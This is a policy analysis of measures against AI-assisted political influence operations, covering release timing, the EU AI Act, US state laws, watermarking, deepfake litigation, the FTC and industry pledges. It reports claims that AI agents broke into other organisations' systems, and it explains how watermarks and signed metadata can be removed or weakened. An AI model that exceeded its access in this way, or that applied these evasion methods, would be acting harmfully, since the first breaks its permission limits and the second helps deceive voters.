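Public exposure may also change what operators do. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, as finding that one Russian operation used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. The operators seem to have cut back on such images instead of getting them from another company. But they turned to AI-generated video, apparently using other companies' tools.

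### What a delay buys

Suppose a developer finishes a tool for imitating politicians' voices on 1 August. An equally good downloadable tool will appear on 1 November, whatever the developer does. Once either tool is available, misuse does 2 points of harm in an ordinary month and 20 in the month before an election. Honest users, such as film studios, lose 5 points of benefit for every month without either tool. The table compares each release date with an immediate release.

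| Release date | Harm prevented if the election is in late October | Harm prevented if the election is in late April | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 October | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 November | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 February | 24 | 6 | 15 |

A delay until November is worthwhile if the election is in October, since it prevents 24 points of harm and the loss to honest users is 15. If the election is in April, the same delay prevents only 6 points of harm, because propagandists will have the other tool by then. Waiting until February prevents no further harm in either case and costs the developer three months of sales. The shorter delays also do more harm than good in this example. A company that waits a month to show that it is being careful, then releases the tool just before the most intense part of the campaign, inconveniences its users for little benefit.

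Developers can't know in advance when the rival tool will appear. Among the open models for which Raschka gives a lag at launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Llama 3.1 405B 71, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130. If these are a guide, a developer that withheld a tool 60 days before an election would have kept an equivalent from propagandists until the vote in all four cases. Withholding it 90 days before would have worked in two cases, and 120 days before in one.

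The rival tool might also be another company's hosted product, which could appear well before a downloadable one. The first developer's delay would then protect voters only until that product launches, unless the other company screens its users carefully. In that case, the protection could last until somebody publishes an open version.

A developer with customers worldwide can't postpone every release until no elections are near, because there will often be one somewhere in the next three months. It could instead withhold only one risky feature, such as imitating real people's voices, either everywhere or just in the country about to vote. Blocking the feature in that country would stop some domestic users but not a foreign operator with a VPN.

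### Substitutes that are worse or harder to use

The example assumes that the substitute is as good and as easy to use. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that using language models well took technical knowledge and infrastructure, and that simple tools could bring in propagandists who lacked the knowledge. Running a large downloaded model still requires powerful hardware, owned or rented, and someone who can set it up. But price may push operators toward open models. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much to use as the leading closed one and scored only slightly lower.

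Suppose 50 groups want to use fake voices. Ten are large organisations that would each run 20 campaigns a year, and 40 are small groups that would each run one, for a total of 240 campaigns. The leading developer withholds its tool, and the only substitute is hard to install. All 40 small groups give up, but the ten large ones have technical staff and switch to the substitute. The developer has stopped 80% of the groups but only 17% of the campaigns, since 200 still go ahead. If the substitute's voices are less convincing and make each campaign 10% less effective, the campaigns' total effect is a quarter lower than it would have been with the developer's tool.

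One developer's restraint is therefore likely to hinder amateurs and small firms more than it hinders governments. That is still useful, because small operators gain the most from AI, but the protection may not last. Somebody could build a simple app around the open model, and most of the 40 small groups could then start work.

### When a release speeds up imitation

A leading company's release could also make the substitute arrive sooner. Rivals learn from it that a product is possible and that customers want it, and their engineers can study it. Rivals can also copy the model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic described one such case as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026)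 reports that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.

Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model Raschka's 93-day figure is based on. If Anthropic's accusations are right, open models may trail closed ones by only a few months partly because their developers can copy the closed models. But it's unclear how much time copying would have saved Moonshot; it could have been a week or a year.

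Delaying a release can slow rivals that would have copied the product. A rival might, for example, need nine months to build a voice tool on its own but only three once it can study the leader's product.

- If the leader releases now, the rival's tool appears in month 3.
- If the leader waits four months, the rival's tool appears in month 7.
- If the leader waits six months or more, the rival's tool appears in month 9, because the rival finishes without help.

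If the rival's progress depends on the release, a delay can postpone the rival's tool by as much as six months, even though the lag after a release is only three. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes public, so his figure doesn't measure how long open developers would have taken without a release to follow. The limit of three months on a delay's effect is right only if the rival's progress doesn't depend on the release.

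Withholding a product doesn't prevent imitation if the developer announces what it can do. Brown University students reproduced GPT-2 after OpenAI had published its technical paper but while it was still withholding the full model. A developer that wanted to slow its imitators would also have to keep quiet about the ability, but then researchers and election officials would have less time to prepare for it.

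It is hard to tell imitation from independent work. AI companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of engineers, so two of them may develop the same capability within weeks of each other without either copying. Knowing when each project began would help. A rival that was already training a voice model before the leader's announcement did not get the idea from the announcement, though it may have hurried to finish because of it.

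### Records that could settle the question

AI companies could learn what operators do after a ban by comparing records. They could share coded versions of banned users' phone numbers, payment details and habits, so that each company could look for matches without seeing the originals. OpenAI and Anthropic already exchange some information about particular cases, but a few tips aren't enough to measure how often banned operators switch to another company.

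Suppose one company bans 200 operators in a year. Within three months, 30 of them have returned under new names and another 90 have turned up at other AI companies. The remaining 80 may have given up, or they may be running downloaded models. Social media platforms could then check whether those 80 operators' fake accounts are still posting. If 50 of them are as active as before, the ban has stopped at most 30 of the 200, or 15%. The true figure could be lower, since some of the operators who seem to have stopped may have moved to platforms that took no part in the study.

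The same records could show how much a ban hinders the operators who continue. Researchers could compare how often each operator posted, how many languages it used, and how many mistakes it made in the months before and after the ban. If operators who switched to an open model posted half as much for several months, the ban would have been useful even if few operators gave up.

Researchers could also repeat Raschka's calculation for the abilities that propagandists want. They would play cloned voices to listeners, or have volunteers debate models, using the same test for each new closed and open model. For voice cloning, they should record both when an open model first matches a closed one and when most listeners first mistake an open model's clone for the real voice. The second date could come long before the first.

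## What laws and regulators can require

If one developer withholds a tool, this often delays propagandists by only a few months, because another company soon offers a similar one. A law can bind the other companies too, and a large enough penalty removes the advantage of releasing first. Some laws apply before a developer releases a model, some at release, and others only after somebody has misused it.

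| Law | Whom it binds | Effect on the incentive to release first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU | Every developer must spend time on testing, and a careless one risks a fine or losing the market | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Almost none where propaganda is concerned | In force since 1 January 2026 |
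| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Almost none where propaganda is concerned | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and users of systems that generate content | No provider gains customers by leaving out the mark | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for the marking of older systems' output |
| China's labelling rules | AI services and platforms in China | The same, within China | In force since 1 September 2025 |
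| US state laws on election deepfakes | Mostly people who make or spread fakes, sometimes platforms | Little, because the developer rarely pays | A judge struck down two Californian laws in August 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | A company risks punishment if it exaggerates its safeguards | Investigation of AI developers under way |

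### Testing under the EU's AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act could stop a release because a model is too good at manipulating people. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in that category. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

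A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, while one that declines must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

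The EU definition is wider than Google's threshold. It emphasises long conversations but isn't limited to them, so it could cover a model that writes comments for human operators to post. It also includes persuasion without deception, which worked about as well as manipulation in Google's policy studies.

A signatory with a new model must take these steps:

1. It completes a safety framework at least two weeks before release and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
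2. It works out how the model could enable manipulation, then tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The code treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations.
3. It has independent experts test the model as well, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified.
4. It compares the results with tiers of risk that it has defined in advance, and leaves a margin for error.
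5. It releases the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Staged release is one of the safeguards that the code suggests.
6. It gives the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the day of release. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

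The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not discover a bad decision until the public has the model, which is too late if people have already downloaded the weights.

The fourth step requires developers to define measurable tiers of model capability for the four listed risks, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. Some signatories' published policies seem to conflict with this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, and Google has a threshold but defines it without numbers. Both companies may have given the AI Office more detail than they published. If they haven't, the Office could insist on tiers, which would partly restore the test that OpenAI dropped in April 2025.

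The code also makes it harder to justify a release by pointing to a rival's model. A developer can skip some of the work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but it must know enough about the reference model, including its parameters, to assess it fully, so a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify. However, developers may consider what other models on the market can do when they analyse a risk, so they could still make the marginal-risk argument at that stage.

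Other parts of the Act deal with manipulation more directly but reach fewer cases. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Their providers will have to meet stricter requirements from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed the deadline. A general chatbot isn't intended for that purpose, even if a propagandist uses it that way.

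### Who signed, and what the EU can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

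Companies that decline to sign the EU code of practice lose the legal certainty that signatories enjoy, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) explained that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits give a cautious company some reward for its effort, though Meta evidently thought them too small.

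Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, wherever they are based. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

A fine of this size may not deter a company by itself. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million. If it could earn an extra €200 million by releasing two months early, it would expect to profit unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was more than one in three. Losing access to European customers could cost it much more. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026,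 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer for incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. None of these accounts mentions manipulation.

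The EU's capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. In October the Commission was still drafting its procedure for fines. The draft would give it five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer deciding whether to rush out a model before an election might not expect a penalty until long after the vote.

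### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

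The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

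An ordinary influence operation meets neither part of this definition. It rarely kills anybody or destroys property, and writing propaganda for a human operator isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. If a foreign government used a model to run 100,000 false personas and changed the result of a national election, SB 53 would not have required the developer to test for this or to report it.

New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. Unlike California's law, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". But critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that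 removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk.

Both states therefore define severe harm roughly as OpenAI did when it limited the term to deaths, injuries and financial losses. A legislature could add large-scale covert manipulation of voters to the definition, but it would need a way to measure that harm, and the evidence on the effects of influence operations is still poor. It would be easier to require developers to test for manipulation and publish the results, without making them prove that a model is safe.

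### Duties to mark AI content

Marking rules apply once a product reaches the public. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, including those of open-source systems, to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires people and organisations to disclose deepfakes they publish, as well as some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, the duty to disclose doesn't apply when a person reviews AI-assisted content before publication.

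The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed the marking duty for some systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1744. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has now passed, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that breaching the duty can bring the same maximum fine as breaching the rules on general-purpose models.

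China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further in some ways. AI services must add labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these labels and tell users whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the service must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

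China also requires a security assessment before the launch of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. This shows that a government can check such products in advance, but the same rules require content to uphold "core socialist values", so they protect the state from criticism as well as the public from deception. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. When a foreign operator runs downloaded Chinese weights on a private computer, no Chinese service adds the labels to the output.

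Marking a file takes little time, so these duties will hardly delay a release. They do limit competition over convenience, because no image generator can attract customers by leaving out the mark if all of them have to include it. But Article 50(2) requires only a machine-readable mark, so Google would not have to restore the visible watermark it dropped from Gemini's images in 2026 if the invisible one meets that requirement.

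### How marks work and how they fail

Provenance marking usually means one of two techniques. With signed metadata, which the C2PA standard uses, the generator attaches a record of which tool made the file and when. The record includes a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the generator signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since.

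Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many programs discard metadata when they convert or compress an image. Viewers can't conclude anything from its absence, because most ordinary photographs have no signed metadata either.

The generator embeds an invisible watermark in the content by making tiny changes to the pixels or sound in a pattern that a detector can find. The pattern can survive some cropping and compression, but a determined operator may be able to destroy it by adding noise or having another model redraw the picture. Detectors usually recognise only the watermarks they were built for, so a platform may need a different detector for each developer.

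Text leaves little room for a hidden mark. One method makes a model secretly favour half of the possible words at each point in a sentence. About 50% of the words in ordinary text would be favoured ones by chance, whereas a marked model might use 70%. A 200-word article from that model would have about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word comment would have about 14 instead of 10, but so would about 6% of comments of that length written by people, counting those with more than 14. A platform that removed every comment with 14 or more favoured words would therefore remove nearly 60,000 out of a million genuine ones. Marking is weakest for the short posts that many influence operations produce, and an operator can weaken the mark in longer text by rewording it.

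Another problem is that marks won't cover every fake. If 600 of 1,000 fake videos came from tools that apply marks, and half of those marks disappeared before the videos reached an audience, platforms could recognise 300 of the fakes and would miss 700. Serious operators would probably choose a tool that doesn't apply marks, or download an open model and delete the code that adds them. People used to seeing labels may then trust the unlabelled fakes more than they would have otherwise.

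An operator can also misuse a genuine mark by putting a real recording of a politician through an AI editing tool, changing almost nothing, and then citing the mark as evidence that the recording is fake.

Marks still help with careless users and fakes that spread by accident, and they help investigators trace content back to a tool. A legislature that wants marks to do more would also have to put duties on platforms, as China has, because a hidden mark is useless unless somebody checks for it.

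### Deepfake laws and political speech

In September 2024 California passed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing "materially deceptive content" about an election during the 120 days before it, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Recipients could sue for damages, as JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) explains. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

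Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued after making a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839, and California did not appeal, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, Kohls's lawyers.

The obstacle was the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government normally has to show a compelling interest and prove that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. False statements can still be protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that protecting lies as fully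 as true speech would be a further step, and that some lower courts had struck down bans on lying in campaigns.

On 29 August 2025, Judge Mendez struck down California's AB 2839, ruling that it both censored and compelled speech, as Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported. He found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect the state's compelling interest in honest elections. He wrote that California could not "preemptively sterilize political content", according to The Washington Times (2025). Satirists could avoid liability by labelling their work, but he had found earlier that the label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

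AB 2655 failed instead because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The law professor Eric Goldman had predicted this problem in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (2024). California's attorney general eventually agreed that the two laws conflicted, as Security Boulevard's *Red Pilling of Politics* (2025) describes, and the judge ruled against AB 2655 the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes both California laws as part of a wider set of state measures on election deepfakes.

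A ruling by one district judge doesn't bind courts in other states. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused on procedural grounds to block that state's deepfake law. Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law, and a second plaintiff had waited too long to sue, so the decision is little help in judging whether such laws are constitutional.

### Why testing and disclosure may fare better

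A testing rule would require a company to test its product before selling it, whichever party its users support. Officials would not have to decide which political statements are deceptive, and the people whose speech the First Amendment protects most strongly, such as Kohls, would not have to label or delete anything.

Courts have also accepted many disclosure rules. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test to rules that make businesses disclose factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements for political advertisements, even though the court struck down limits on corporate spending. When Judge Mendez first blocked AB 2839, a separate California law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements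 stayed in force, according to *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

Courts can still block disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. Requiring developers to say which political answers count as misinformation would have the same weakness. It would be safer to make them publish how much a model changed people's opinions in a standard experiment, because they would be reporting a measurement rather than an opinion.

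A state would find it harder to defend a law that barred a model for scoring too high on political persuasion, because the developer could argue that the state was suppressing speech for being convincing. It could more easily defend a requirement for identity checks or monitoring on accounts that run many personas, since these measures target concealment. But the First Amendment also protects anonymous political writing, as the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), so a ban on all pseudonyms would fail.

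Laws against foreign influence operations are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than laws against domestic ones. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on most foreign nationals spending money to influence American elections, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. Congress could probably restrict paid AI services for covert foreign campaigns on similar grounds, but to comply, developers would have to find out who their customers were.

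### Liability after harm

Courts can also hold developers liable for the damage a release causes. In principle, this would give every developer a reason to wait for better safeguards, without a regulator having to decide what those are. In practice, courts and regulators usually act against someone else first. After the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant who commissioned it, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Neither penalty applied to the company whose tool had cloned the voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in June 2025.

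A victim who sues a developer has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused a loss. This is easier when there is an identifiable injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. The judge allowed much of the case to continue and was not ready at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants later settled. A candidate defamed by a fake video might have a comparable claim, but a voter misled by hundreds of small posts probably would not. Courts have also not resolved whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the harmful text.

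The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to elections. Liability therefore does little to discourage developers from releasing propaganda tools early unless legislators define a new kind of harm or let a public authority sue on behalf of voters.

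### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

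The FTC's authority over deception could apply to influence operations, though nothing it has confirmed concerns them. If a company advertised that its image generator blocked fake pictures of candidates, and the company's own tests showed that it usually didn't, the FTC could treat the claim as misleading. This would protect careful developers from competitors that make false safety claims.

Punishing companies for deceptive claims could discourage them from making promises. A company that never claimed to block election fakes has deceived nobody, so its lawyers may advise it to say less. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company promised nothing. But it must show that the practice does consumers substantial harm, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it, which would be difficult with propaganda. The FTC also usually can't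 fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order.

The inquiry may still make developers more cautious. Curi reported that Anthropic warned investors the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But a broad investigation with no clear standard could equally lead companies to avoid attention from whoever is in government rather than make their releases safer.

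### Federal moves to override state laws

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which also describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law. The Trump administration wants to stop states from filling the gap. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to consider withholding some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome.

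Congress can override a state law. A federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it, and an executive order can't repeal one. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

The most ambitious proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a draft of which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)) and require audits of frontier developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).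 A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

A suspension of this kind would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, but not laws about how campaigns use deepfakes. It would remove little existing protection against propaganda, since neither of those two laws covers influence operations. But for three years it would stop states from extending them to cover manipulation. Federal audits could make up for this only if auditors had to test for manipulation.

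Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could veto a bill, so a federal standard would probably need some Republican support. His administration has so far shown much more concern about hacking than about propaganda.

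## What agreements among developers and with governments can achieve

Developers can make promises to one another and work with officials without a new law. These arrangements can cover influence operations, which American laws on frontier models do not, but they are easier to abandon than a law.

### Election pledges

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI in elections. It eventually had 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and X, according to the conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The signatories made eight commitments. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported that these included developing ways to watermark, detect and label realistic AI content, and assessing models for the risk of abuse.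 The companies also promised to deal with deceptive content on their platforms and tell the public how they were doing so.

The accord covered images, audio and video that faked candidates or officials or misled people about how to vote. It did not cover text, such as written comments posted by a network of false personas. It also did not require a company to withhold a model that did badly in the company's own assessment.

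The Brennan Center called the promises "entirely unenforceable" and noted that they came with no way to measure progress. A year later, its review *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that several signatories had supplied evidence of progress. It judged that one signatory had met four commitments, partly met three and failed one, although the company had not answered the Center's request for information. The reviewers accepted the companies' written claims without checking them, so the scores show how well companies reported on their work, which may differ from how many fakes they stopped. By the time of the review, the period the accord covered had ended, and Just Security complained that the accord had lacked concrete benchmarks.

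Before the 2026 midterms, companies made separate announcements. Google and Microsoft described election safeguards in September. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Microsoft acknowledged that election information is difficult for AI because it "changes quickly and can be incomplete". Five weeks later, both companies' chatbots repeated a false accusation against James Talarico. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rules already barred covert political campaigns, published investigations of such campaigns in the months before the vote.

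Outsiders could check a more specific pledge. An image-generation company could promise that no more than 5 of 100 agreed prompts would produce a realistic picture of ballot fraud, and let an independent institute run the prompts every month until the election. The company would still pay no fine if it broke the pledge, but voters and journalists would know it had done so.

### Sharing information about banned operators

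Companies already exchange tips about particular operations, as they did in the Iranian and Kenyan cases. The most useful details are often mundane, such as a phone number, a payment card, a website's registration or the name of a fake journalist.

Developers could share information about influence operations more regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum has focused on weapons and cyberattacks, but its members could also use the agreement to share information about false personas. People running influence operations also download models from Chinese developers that don't belong to the Forum.

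Several things discourage companies from sharing more information about misuse. Privacy laws in Europe and the United States limit what a company can reveal about its customers and their messages. Rivals can also learn from a detailed warning how a company detects misuse, and if the warning leaks, the people running influence operations can learn how to avoid detection. If companies agree to refuse the same customers, a court may treat the agreement as a group boycott under antitrust law.

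Sharing ban lists would also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts as suspected propagandists and is wrong about 50 of them. If four other companies copy the list, those 50 people lose access to five services instead of one, and some may be dissidents who had good reason to hide their identity. Companies can reduce this danger by exchanging evidence and deciding separately whom to ban.

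In 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits for exchanging technical signs of cyberattacks. That protection doesn't cover a list of fake journalists, so companies that want to share one have to rely on their lawyers' reading of the general law.

### Common standards and outside evaluators

Rival developers can also agree to test their models in the same way or to let outsiders inspect their work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). The models were already public, so the results came too late to influence their release.

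Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

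On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord left room for later legislation (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Earlier that month, Karpf had asked whether the public should let the industry police itself at all.

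Such agreements hold only if a developer that breaks them is likely to be caught. In the repeated two-developer example, a developer that secretly cuts its safeguards gains 3 points immediately, but loses 2 in every later round if someone exposes it and the agreement collapses.

Suppose a developer values each round 90% as much as the one before. All the later rounds together are then worth nine times the present one, so the developer would lose 18 points if its cheating were exposed. Cheating for a round is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 3 in 18, or about 17%. A less patient developer that values each round only 70% as much as the one before would lose about 4.7 points, so evaluators would have to catch cheating 64% of the time to deter it. The example also assumes that evaluators never accuse an honest developer, because a false alarm would end the agreement too.

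Without inspectors, a company that does little to police influence operations would probably not be caught, because rivals can't see how many investigators it employs or how many suspicious accounts it ignores. Embedded evaluators could see both, but they would need a company commitment to check compliance against, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for manipulation.

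Outsiders could also test a company's monitoring directly. They could open 50 accounts that behave like a small influence operation and write comments for invented voters, with permission from the company's managers but without warning its investigators. They would not post any of the comments. If one company banned 40 of the accounts within a month and another banned 10, regulators and rivals would learn more from the difference than from the companies' published policies.

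Verification matters even more when a commitment depends on what rivals do, as some in Anthropic's safety framework do. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic in giving evaluators access is fairly easy to check, because the evaluators can confirm whether OpenAI has given it to them. If two companies each promised to monitor propaganda as carefully as the other, neither would know what its promise required until someone measured how carefully both were monitoring.

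### The antitrust lawsuit

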